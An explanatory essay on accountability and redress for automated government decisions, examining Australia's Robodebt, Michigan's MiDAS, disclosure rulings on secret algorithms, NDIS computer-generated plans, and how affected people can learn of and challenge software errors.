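The alternative to software is usually a busy official, whose decisions can also be arbitrary. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) collects evidence that people tire, forget things and favour information that confirms what they already believe. In the United States, decisions on disability benefit claims differ markedly between officials, and criminal sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race. Someone who loses her benefit because her file went to a strict official has also suffered an injustice, and she is even less likely to discover the reason, since the official may not realise they are strict.

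Software can remove that kind of variation and reach people quickly. South Africa set up its grant within months of the start of the pandemic, and more than 16 million people benefited in its early stages. Offices that had to interview everyone in person could hardly have reached so many people so quickly during a lockdown.

Software may also predict better than people do. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that an algorithm could reduce the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime. Another study suggested that an algorithm could help inspectors find up to six times as many additional violators of water pollution rules. Both figures are projections of what might happen if agencies adopted the algorithms. They are also little evidence of how well software would make judgements such as what counts as income.

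Coglianese and Lai argue that a flawed program may be easier to correct than a large number of officials, though they acknowledge that a program can inherit bias from the past decisions it learns from. Correction can still be slow even after somebody has found the flaw, as it was with Colorado's income limit for cancer patients.

They conclude that an agency should ask whether a particular tool does better than its current process. The agency cannot tell from the cases in the Netherlands and South Africa, because they became famous for going wrong, and benefits that arrive on time don't prompt parliamentary inquiries. It cannot tell from figures for the average official either, since its own staff may be unusually good or its program unusually poor.

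A fair comparison would take a random sample of new claims and have each one decided three ways: by officials without the software, by the software with its usual sign-off, and by officials who see the output and have time to read the file. A separate panel, unaware of the three results, would then establish the right answer. It would need to interview each claimant because the file may leave out a relevant fact. To avoid harming anyone during the trial, the agency could pay each claimant according to whichever result was best for them.

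The researchers would need to count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful payments, because losing food money harms a family more than overpaying the same amount harms a treasury. They would also need to record how much each person lost, whether some groups lost more than others, and how long each error took to correct. This would take several months of results, since in the example of the two offices, a single month would show only that the program made half as many mistakes, not that they always fell on the same 4,000 people. An agency that discovered this pattern might reasonably keep the program and pay officials to identify those people.

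## Who answers when the system is wrong?

An official who refuses every foreign applicant can lose her job for it, but when a program wrongly refuses the same 4,000 people every month, there may be nobody whose conduct looks bad enough to punish.

In the invented rent scheme, suppose the contractor typed a cap of 800 because a manager wanted to hold spending down. Another manager shortened the application form, a lawyer checked the wording of the letter but not the code, and the Secretary approved the system after reading a two-page summary. The clerk signed for 360 because the screen showed 360. Each can give a true but partial explanation, and the tenant is still 50 a month short. Ordinary bureaucracies also have this problem of many hands, but software makes it worse because the choices that decided a case may be years old, and the people who made them may work for someone else by the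 time anybody complains.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argues that the human operator of an automated system commonly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and those who built it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over at once. They made serious mistakes, but much of the public discussion treated those mistakes as the whole explanation.

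The rent clerk could easily become a moral crumple zone, because her signature is on the letter. The Detroit police chief did something similar when he blamed sloppy investigators for a false facial recognition match. But an operator can also be at fault. The clerk deserves some of the blame if she had twenty minutes, the full file and the power to change the amount, but did not open the file. If she had seven minutes and a manager who punished overrides, most of the blame belongs to the people above her.

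In two scandals, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of taking benefits they were not entitled to, and both ended up in court.

### How Robodebt created a debt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used tax records to find people it might have overpaid. According to the Federal Court ruling that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

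The scheme made a simple arithmetical error. Australian law bases a person's benefit on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only a total from each employer, often for a whole year. The scheme divided that total evenly between the fortnights and treated the result as her real income.

Suppose a casual worker at a stadium can receive a benefit of $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (The real rules are more complicated.) For half the year there are few events, so she earns $100 a fortnight and claims the benefit. For the other half she earns $1,600 a fortnight and claims nothing. She reports every dollar correctly. Her yearly earnings are 13 × $100 + 13 × $1,600 = $22,100, which averages $850 a fortnight.

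| | 13 quiet fortnights | 13 busy fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $100 | $1,600 |
| Benefit she claimed and received | $500 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $850 | $850 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | 500 − 0.5 × (850 − 100) = $125 | $125, but she did not claim |
| Alleged overpayment | $375 | $0 |

The program calculates that the government overpaid her by 13 × $375 = $4,875. The 10 per cent penalty that the scheme could add would bring the bill to $5,362.50, although she actually owes nothing. Averaging would not have harmed someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady full-time wages rarely claim unemployment benefits.

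Deanna Amato, a local government worker in Melbourne, had received benefits while studying. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink, the government's benefits office, sent eight letters about a discrepancy to an address she had left, then raised a debt of $2,754 and took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. After she went to court, Centrelink finally asked her former employer and bank what she had earned, and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

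### Taking out the people who checked

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's overview of what changed. Previously, a mismatch only led a compliance officer to look at the file, telephone the person and, if necessary, get detailed pay records from the employer. Officers did this in about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. The new scheme was to include 866,857 reviews covering three past years, about 14 times as many per year, and most of the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the reviews.

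The department therefore transferred the officers' work to the people under suspicion. They had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months and some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that the computer would average the earnings of most of the others.

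Elish wrote about operators, but in Robodebt there was often no operator left to blame, and the department blamed the recipient instead. It treated her silence as proof that she had misreported her income, and penalised her for it. A recipient who had moved house could therefore owe money because she had not answered a letter she never saw.

### The advice that did not reach Cabinet

In November 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that the averaging proposal did not accord with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Social Services was responsible for benefits policy, while Human Services made the payments. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers in a paper that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and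 later prime minister, signed the paper and told the two departments to work on the necessary changes.

By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging or legal risk. It said that officials would not change how they assessed income, which the Royal Commission called false. Cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal on 25 March. To change the law, the government would have had to tell Parliament that it wanted to recalculate, years later, benefits people had received under the old rules. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would have met strong opposition.

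Officials had a second chance to stop the scheme in early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many complaints and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Officials at Social Services gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of the 2014 advice. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for another two and a half years. Tribunal members had repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the department did not change the scheme.

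The scheme ended quickly once a court was about to rule. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. On 19 November the press reported that Human Services would stop relying on averaging alone. On 25 November the government conceded that Amato's debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund had all been unlawful. Two days later Justice Davies made orders with both sides' consent. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes her order, which stated that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in that amount. Amato received $92 in interest and her legal costs. Because the government conceded, no official had to explain the scheme to the judge.

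### Paying for it

A class action began the same month, and the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021. The government paid $112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for people whose money it had taken. The government also had to drop the invalid debts, on top of refunds it had already promised. The settlement did not establish who had known what, but in approving it Justice Murphy said the failure should have been obvious to senior public servants and the responsible minister, according to Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Part II* (2023).

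A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. The Commission could demand documents and testimony, and it uncovered thousands of papers that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Some supported adding a much more serious claim to the class action, misfeasance in public office. To win, a claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of the harm or was recklessly indifferent to it. The claimants accused five senior officials but sought payment from the government.

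The parties agreed on a new settlement in 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million in addition to the $112 million: $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. People who repaid money on an unlawful debt can receive $1,750 without proving any loss. Others must show that the debt harmed them to receive $1,000, and anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

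About 116,000 people have registered. After the litigation funder takes $35 million, the compensation is at most about $3,800 per registered person, and any money left over returns to the government. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected to run until March 2027 and individual payments to start in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years for an individual payment.

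Beach called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". He thought the claimants would have found it hard to prove what individual officials knew, but that if they had proved it, making the government liable for those officials would have been "smooth sailing". The settlement was a reasonable bargain for people who needed money, but it means that no court will decide whether anyone committed misfeasance, and it left personal responsibility for other bodies to determine.

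### From the front desk to the minister

These inquiries judged frontline staff more favourably than a reader of Elish might expect. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission stated that junior and frontline officers had properly raised concerns and that their superiors had not listened. These officers could have explained what was wrong with the scheme years before a judge asked, but they had no power over it.

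According to the same statement, independent reviewers found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The statement named only the two former heads of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell breached the code 12 times, including by failing in 2017 to make sure anyone sought legal advice about the scheme. The reviewers did not uphold an allegation that she had misled Cabinet. Renée Leon breached the code 13 times, including by telling the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain".

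Neither faced a penalty, because the government cannot discipline people who have left the public service. If they apply to work for it again in the next five years, they must disclose the findings if asked. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* explains that Parliament had to amend the Public Service Act in August 2024 to remove any doubt that the Commissioner could investigate former agency heads. Four officials who were still employed faced recommended sanctions ranging from reprimands to demotion, though one retired before being sanctioned. The people with the most authority therefore received the least formal punishment, largely because they had already left.

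The findings about ministers seem to conflict. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He knew that the plan used averaging and that officials had said it needed new legislation, but he did not ask why a later paper said it did not. The Royal Commission referred him and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that he had not acted corruptly. AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair* reports that the anti-corruption body attributed his failure to spot misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison welcomed the result and said that ministers must be able to rely on what their departments tell them.

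That is true of most technical matters, since no minister can check every figure. It is a weaker defence for someone who had signed a paper with the opposite advice a few weeks earlier. The two bodies were also answering different questions. A minister can fail to ask a question he should have asked without being corrupt, and in Australia the usual penalty for such a failure is political. Morrison had already lost an election by the time the Royal Commission reported.

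The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services who helped to develop the proposal, intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other three officials, including Campbell, of corruption.

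Of those involved in the case, Withnell came closest to being a designer who had to answer personally, but he answered for what he told colleagues, not for the design. The Public Service Commissioner made a similar distinction when he wrote that nobody had breached the code "because they had an idea". This protects officials who propose something unwise and let lawyers reject it. It also means that no one has answered individually for the choice to average incomes, which caused the harm.

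Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. The anti-corruption body decides on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions from the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial. Compelling witnesses to answer gives an inquiry a fuller explanation, but it sometimes prevents a conviction. Centrelink took $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's account in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), she called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

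### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, or chose the wrong option, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

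Fraud carried a penalty of four times the overpayment. A claimant accused of fraudulently taking $1,000 therefore owed $5,000 before interest, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds. Claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, including weeks without work. If so, it repeated Robodebt's basic mistake over a shorter averaging period, then treated the difference between averaged and reported earnings as evidence of dishonesty.

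The 93 per cent error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made with no human involvement. The agency reversed 20,965 of them. The rate does not cover all unemployment claims, most of which never led to a fraud finding. A reversal also does not always mean that the person owed nothing, because someone can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

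A later and larger review found that 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement may have prevented some false accusations, though the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways. The agency cannot blame automation for everything, because its staff were involved in many of the wrong findings.

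### Bauserman: can the state owe damages?

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in 2015. They argued that it had violated the Michigan constitution by taking their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The state raised two obstacles that would matter to anyone harmed by a similar system.

One obstacle was that people suing the state had to give notice within six months, which the agency counted from the date of its fraud notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months began when the state took someone's money. Under the agency's rule, people who never saw the fraud notice could have lost their claim before they knew they had one.

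The other question was whether a state can owe money at all for violating its own constitution. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court held 4–3 that it can, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or the legislature has provided an adequate alternative. The dissenting judges thought that creating such a remedy was a job for the legislature. Their objection has some force, since judges cannot easily weigh a large award against the rest of a state budget. But without damages, the agency would at worst have had to return what it had wrongly taken, which would not fully compensate someone whose wages the state had garnished for a year.

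Three months later the state agreed to pay US$20 million, having already refunded about US$21 million. Claimants did not have to prove what any particular official had been thinking, which made their case simpler than a misfeasance claim in Australia. For the same reason, the public learned less from the case about who had chosen the design.

### Cahoo: can the vendor?

Patti Jo Cahoo and four others instead sued in federal court in 2017. Their suit named individual state officials and three companies that had worked on MiDAS: Fast Enterprises, CSG Government Solutions and SAS. The right to due process in the US constitution binds governments, not private firms, so the claimants had to argue that the companies had acted jointly with the state. In 2018 a judge allowed much of the case against the companies to go ahead.

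The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. In January 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claim against them on that ground, though it threw out other claims. It reasoned that people already had a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before losing their benefits, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The court did not decide whether any official or company was liable.

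Holding a software company responsible is hard even when a court is willing to consider it. The company can reply that the agency specified the rules, approved the tests and signed the letters, while the agency can reply that its staff did not understand the code. Who is right may depend on a contract and emails that the claimant has never seen. If the agency told the company to average earnings, the agency should bear the cost, but if it ordered a correct calculation and the company coded a wrong one, the company should.

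A claimant should not have to work out who is responsible for an error before she gets her money back. The simplest arrangement is for the agency to compensate her and then recover what it can from the vendor. This works only if the contract makes the vendor liable for coding errors, so the arrangement would also give agencies a reason to read their contracts more carefully.

### What each scandal produced

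| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Refunds, $112 million, then up to $548.5 million | Refunds of about US$21 million, then US$20 million |
| Findings | Government conceded illegality; a Royal Commission established how it happened | Agency reversed most fraud findings; court held that the state can owe damages |
| Changed law | Former agency heads can face investigation | Staff must examine the facts before a finding of fraud; lower penalties |
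| Personal consequences | 12 officials breached the code and two acted corruptly; no prosecutions from the corruption inquiry | State reassigned the agency's director |

Robodebt has led to far larger payments and a far better account of who did what. Much of the difference comes from its size and from a change of government. The new government set up the Royal Commission to examine a scheme its opponents had run. If the same party had stayed in power, the public might still know only what the 2021 settlement revealed.

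Michigan acted faster on the software. A law passed at the end of 2016 forbids the agency to find intentional fraud solely because a computer has detected a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts first. Michigan's own figures show that the rule's effect depends heavily on what that employee does. Australia has changed how departments present legal advice to Cabinet, but the Royal Commission's proposal for a general law on automated decisions had still not been carried out more than three years later.

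In both places, taxpayers paid the compensation. This is unavoidable, since no official could pay $475 million, and it is fair that the body that benefited from the false debts should repay them. But because the money doesn't come from officials, a large payment puts little direct pressure on the next official choosing between a lawful system and a cheap one.

### Should one official answer for each system?

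One proposal is to name a responsible official for every system before it starts. Her name would be public, and she would sign a statement of what the software does and which law permits it. If the system went wrong, a court or a parliamentary committee would know whom to call. Finland already does part of this, since each deployment decision records who made it.

To test the idea on Robodebt, suppose that in March 2015 an official at Human Services had been required to sign a public statement of the legal basis for averaging. An honest official would have sought legal advice, discovered the problem and refused. A dishonest one might have signed anyway, but the false statement would have been much better evidence than a paragraph missing from a Cabinet paper, and prosecutors would have relied less on admissions they could not use.

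Critics object that this merely creates a scapegoat. The department would probably choose a middle manager who would not control the budget, the contractor or the minister's deadline. After a scandal, everyone above her could point to her signature. Like the clerk, she would be a moral crumple zone, and capable people might refuse the job. An official who takes all the blame for errors but gets no credit for faster payments also has reason to delay a system that would help people.

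The objection holds for an official who has only a title. It is much weaker if she can suspend the system herself, see its error reports and get independent legal advice. Suppose the official responsible for the rent scheme learns about the wheelchair and wants to stop the program, but the Secretary orders her to keep it running. If the Secretary must give that order in writing, responsibility passes to the Secretary. The official's signature should not relieve anyone else of their duties, so the contractor would still answer for bad code and the minister for the policy.

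On those terms, having a named official is better than not having one, mainly because she has a reason to ask questions before anyone is hurt. She cannot replace an inquiry. In Robodebt the decisive facts were spread across two departments and a Cabinet committee, and one person could not have explained them all. Compensation should not depend on proving that she did something wrong, because the tenant is owed the missing 50 a month even if everyone acted carefully.

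## How can an affected person find out and object?

The tenant in the invented rent scheme can't ask for the missing 50 a month until she knows it is missing. She has to learn that a program set her award, find out how it did so, show that the result is wrong, and reach someone with the power to change it. She can fail at any of these steps, and an agency that receives no complaint may conclude that the program works.

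### Learning that software was involved

Journalists often find out before the people affected do. *Government using machine learning to help create draft plans for NDIS participants* (Taylor and Lyons, November 2025) reported that staff at Australia's disability insurance agency were using machine learning to help draft people's support plans. The story relied on documents released under freedom-of-information law, which people whose plans began as those drafts had little reason to request.

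*Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) presents legal scholars' answers to a hypothetical problem in which a restaurant owner applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus and the platform blocks her application without saying why. In France, the agency would have had to tell her that an algorithm processed her case and that she could ask for its rules. Since July 2020, a fully automated refusal without that notice has been void. This gives agencies a strong reason to comply, but an applicant who doesn't know about the algorithm also doesn't know that a notice is missing. It would help if every decision letter had to state whether software contributed, even when it hadn't, because anyone could then see when the statement was missing.

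The restaurant owner might not be sure whether the agency has refused her. The German contributors point out that a message on a screen saying "You are not eligible" could be just information, and she can appeal only a binding decision. In Austria, the blocked application would count as a formal refusal, and an administrative court could establish the facts itself and decide whether she should get the money.

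Conticelli explains in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* that the problem comes from a real Dutch case, and notes that the applicant would never learn whether she had made a clerical mistake. If she had, a one-sentence explanation could have prevented a lawsuit.

### Why the source code may not help

An explanation of the whole system describes the rules or weights that apply to everybody. Reasons for one decision describe how those rules and one person's recorded facts produced her result. The core of the rent program might be a single line:

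award = rate × min(rent, cap) − taper × max(income − allowance, 0)

The tenant could obtain this line and still not know the cap, which the program reads from a separate settings file, or what income the office has recorded for her. Suppose a clerk typed her income as 2,100 instead of 1,200. Her award would then be 0.5 × 800 − 0.2 × 1,100 = 180. She could not find the mistake by reading the code, because the code is correct.

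A more useful letter would say that the office counted only 800 of her 900 in rent because of a cap, that it recorded her income as 2,100, and that with an income of 1,200 she would have received 360. She would notice the wrong income at once, and she could ask who had set the cap. But the letter would list only the facts the program used, so it still wouldn't tell her that the form has no field for her son's wheelchair. It also couldn't show that the program treats one group of tenants worse than another. A researcher or campaign group looking for such patterns needs information about the system and many decisions.

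Giving reasons is harder when a model has learned its own rules. An agency can change one fact, run the model again and report whether the result changes, even if nobody understands how the model works internally. However, many changes might turn a refusal into an approval, and the agency chooses which one to mention.

The reasons given for a decision can also be clear but legally wrong. In California, a county that refuses food benefits must send a notice explaining why. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system for checking these explanations. A language model translates the benefit rules into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the county's explanation is consistent with them. When applied to 50 appeals, the system found explanations that looked reasonable to a human reader but broke legal requirements.

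A failed check means the explanation does not justify the result, but the result may still be right. The 50 cases were all disputes, chosen to cover five topics, so they do not show how common bad explanations are. This kind of checker also relies on a translation of law into code, which could get a statute wrong, just as Colorado's programmers did. It would be most useful for finding doubtful letters for a lawyer to read.

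### Four rulings on secret logic

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set annual budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 many of their budgets fell sharply. The notices gave the new amount without explaining the cut, and the state called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court ordered the state to disclose it. With access to the formula, the claimants' experts found that the state had discarded a large share of its own records as unreliable and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary budgets and violated the participants' right to due process. He ordered the state to repair the tool, test it regularly and explain its results better.

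Disclosure worked in Idaho because the participants had lawyers, who had help from statisticians. A participant who received the formula by mail without that help would probably have learned little from it.

Houston's school district scored teachers on their pupils' test results using a private company's software, whose method was secret, and could dismiss those with low scores. When the teachers sued, their expert saw some confidential material but could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. He did not order the company to give them its code. He reasoned that if a public employer's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop the employer from using it and let the company keep its secret. The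 district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

Under this reasoning, a company's right to protect its method does not oblige the government to buy from it, which resolves the usual objection that disclosure would ruin the vendor. The ruling is less useful to someone who needs to know why she got a particular score. Because the case settled, the judge also never made a final finding that the district had acted unlawfully.

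In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what people must be told about how an automated system reached a result about them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot make trade secrecy an automatic ground for refusal.

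Public bodies must also follow the ruling, but the right to an explanation applies only if the decision is automated in the sense the court adopted in the SCHUFA case. An agency can argue that it owes no such explanation if its officials appear to make the final decision.

The Spanish Supreme Court went furthest in requiring disclosure of source code. BOSCO is government software that electricity suppliers use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount on her bill. Civio, a transparency group, asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to disclose the code, holding that neither reason outweighed the public's interest in seeing how a program applies the law to people's rights.

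Civio had found faults in BOSCO years before this ruling. It worked out from documents describing the program and its test results that the program was refusing the discount to some people who qualified, including some on widows' pensions. Those documents may be more useful than code to most people, since they describe in words what the program is meant to do, but the code is still needed to check whether the program does it.

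Davy argues in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that a scoring system should be as public as the eligibility criteria it applies. That is a good default for software that sets benefit levels. It is less suitable for fraud detection, because people who know exactly what triggers an investigation can avoid it. Even in fraud cases, once an agency has stopped a claimant's payment, it can tell her which facts about her it relied on.

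### When the reviewer runs the same program

Suppose the tenant gets good reasons and asks for a review. If the reviewer has to use the program's result, what she can achieve depends on where the error lies:

| What went wrong | What the tenant needs to show it | Does running the program again help? |
|---|---|---|
| The office recorded her income as 2,100 | The recorded figure and her payslips | Yes, after someone corrects the figure |
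| The form has no field for the wheelchair | Which facts the program ignores | No |
| The cap of 800 conflicts with the Act | The cap and the legal text | No |
| The cap is too low for local rents | Rents for many households | No |

In the last three cases, a diligent reviewer would enter 900 for rent and 1,200 for income, and the program would produce 360 again. The office could report that it had reviewed the award and found no error. To help her, the reviewer needs the power to replace 360 with 410, or at least to disregard the cap.

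In Houston, the software compared teachers with one another, so correcting one teacher's data could change other teachers' scores. The district told teachers that it would have to rerun the analysis for everybody, at considerable cost, and used this as a reason not to correct individual errors promptly. An agency that ranks people against each other should therefore decide before it starts how it will correct one person's result, for example by changing only that result.

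### Computer-generated disability plans in Australia

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities and costs more than $50 billion a year. In December 2025, *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) reported that a program would generate participants' plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The next day, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025) reported that executives had confirmed to a Senate hearing that most participants would no longer be able to appeal to an outside body about their total funding.

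The government had planned to start moving people to the new system in mid-2026. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, states that adults will now start in April 2027 and that everyone should have moved by the end of 2030. An assessor will interview each participant and record how much help they need, and how often, in 12 areas of life such as mobility and self-care. Rules will then convert the answers into a budget. A manual wheelchair might be funded at a set market price, while funding for help with daily activities would depend on an estimated number of hours. A delegate will review the budget before approving the plan.

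Participants will receive a copy of the assessment report, which should help them find factual mistakes. They could not yet see how the answers would be used to calculate a budget, because in August the disability insurance agency was still testing the calculations. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing promised to provide details later in the year. According to its *NDIS rules* (2026), people in an earlier consultation had already asked for clearer information about the assessment and the budget method.

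A participant who disagrees with a plan can ask for an internal review by NDIS staff who did not make the original decision, and can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) says the tribunal's role will not change, because it will still decide in the delegate's place, using the delegate's powers. This is consistent with the earlier reports if the delegate has little power over the amount. Reviewers can currently consider individual supports in a plan, but under the new system they will mainly consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the budget method correctly.

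A man who needs someone with him at night because of seizures can currently ask the tribunal to add a night worker to his plan. Under the new rules, he can win if the assessor failed to record the seizures. But if the assessor recorded them accurately and the method allows too few hours, the tribunal will apparently have nothing to correct.

The tribunal can arrange a replacement assessment, in whole or in part. This is better than running the same answers through the program again, because a second assessor may notice something the first one missed, but the new answers still go into the same budget method. The department also warns that a replacement may lower a person's assessed needs, which could deter people with a reasonable case who cannot risk losing what they have. People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated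 NDIS Plans’* objects that the tribunal will only be able to trigger a reassessment by the original decision-maker, not vary the plan. In a statement distributed by Medianet (2025), the researcher Dr van Toorn similarly expected plans to go back to the agency to be "re-made" with "the original tool". The department's fact sheet does not fully answer these objections, because it never says that the tribunal can set an amount the method would not produce.

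The government's aim is reasonable. The department says current planning has no standard way to record what support a person needs, and that this leads to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. Publishing the budget method in legal rules would also improve on the home-care algorithm, whose equations were missing from the regulations. But a public, consistent method can still give some people too little. Giving the tribunal a narrow power to depart from the method, for cases where it would leave someone without essential support, would preserve most of that consistency.

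The law has also moved towards fuller automation. Parliament passed a wider package of changes to the scheme on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). The package allows the agency to automate decisions in the scheme, subject to protections and requirements for how it does so, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The package also requires an independent review, which must consider the effect on appeal rights. The review is due to begin in October 2027, six months after the first participants move, when few of them are likely to have completed an appeal.

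### One appeal or one lawsuit

An individual appeal is usually the quickest way for one person to get her money, but it does little for anyone else. If a program wrongly refuses 4,000 people, 5 per cent of them appeal and all of those win, the agency pays 200 people and keeps refusing the other 3,800. The agency may even prefer paying those 200 to fixing the program. Robodebt kept using income averaging after tribunals had repeatedly ruled against it in individual cases.

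A challenge to the whole system can help people who never complained. It also makes expert evidence affordable, because thousands of claimants can share the cost of one statistician. Separate appeals would probably not have overturned the Idaho formula or the Houston scores, since no single participant or teacher could have shown what was wrong with the method.

Such challenges are slow. The Idaho case began in 2012 and produced its main ruling four years later, and Civio waited seven years for an order to disclose BOSCO's code. They also depend on a union, charity or law firm taking an interest. A court that strikes down a formula does not work out what each person should have received, so the agency still has to reconsider thousands of cases.

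The two routes would work better together. When an appeal reveals a fault in the program, rather than a mistake in one person's data, the agency should have to search its records for everyone the fault affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal. This is easier with software faults than with human error, because an agency can search for every tenant whose rent exceeded 800 but has no record of which cases were affected by a clerk's bad mood.

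### Who should have to prove it?

A person who asks a court to overturn a decision normally has to show what was wrong with it. A merits reviewer may impose no formal burden of proof, but a claimant who has only a letter will struggle to cast doubt on a computer's calculation.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how dangerous it is to assume that software is right. After Parliament repealed a safeguard in 1999, English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Hundreds of people who ran local post offices were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting after prosecutors relied on accounts from a faulty system called Horizon. The accused could see a shortfall on the screen, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence of faults.

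The fairest rule is for each side to prove what it is better placed to know. The tenant should show her rent and her income, because she has the lease and the payslips. The agency should show which facts the program used, where it got them, which rules it applied, and that those rules match the law. If the program took a figure from another agency's database and she disputes it, the agency should have to check it. Zußner and Wang record that a court in Tallinn took a compatible view in cases about permits to fell trees, stating that an authority remains responsible for justifying its decision even if a computer program proposed it. That statement is still untested, because the authority in those cases had not used AI.

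The work of answering challenges depends mostly on record-keeping, though agencies may object that people would dispute every unwelcome result and force officials to defend the software each time. If 2 per cent of the forty thousand tenants asked for proof, and the system could print a full record that an official checked in ten minutes, the work would take about 133 hours, or less than a month of one official's time. Proving that the program's rules match the law takes longer, but the agency needs to do that only once for each version, and should do it before using that version. If the agency can't reconstruct how it reached 360, the reviewer should decide the award afresh on the tenant's evidence.

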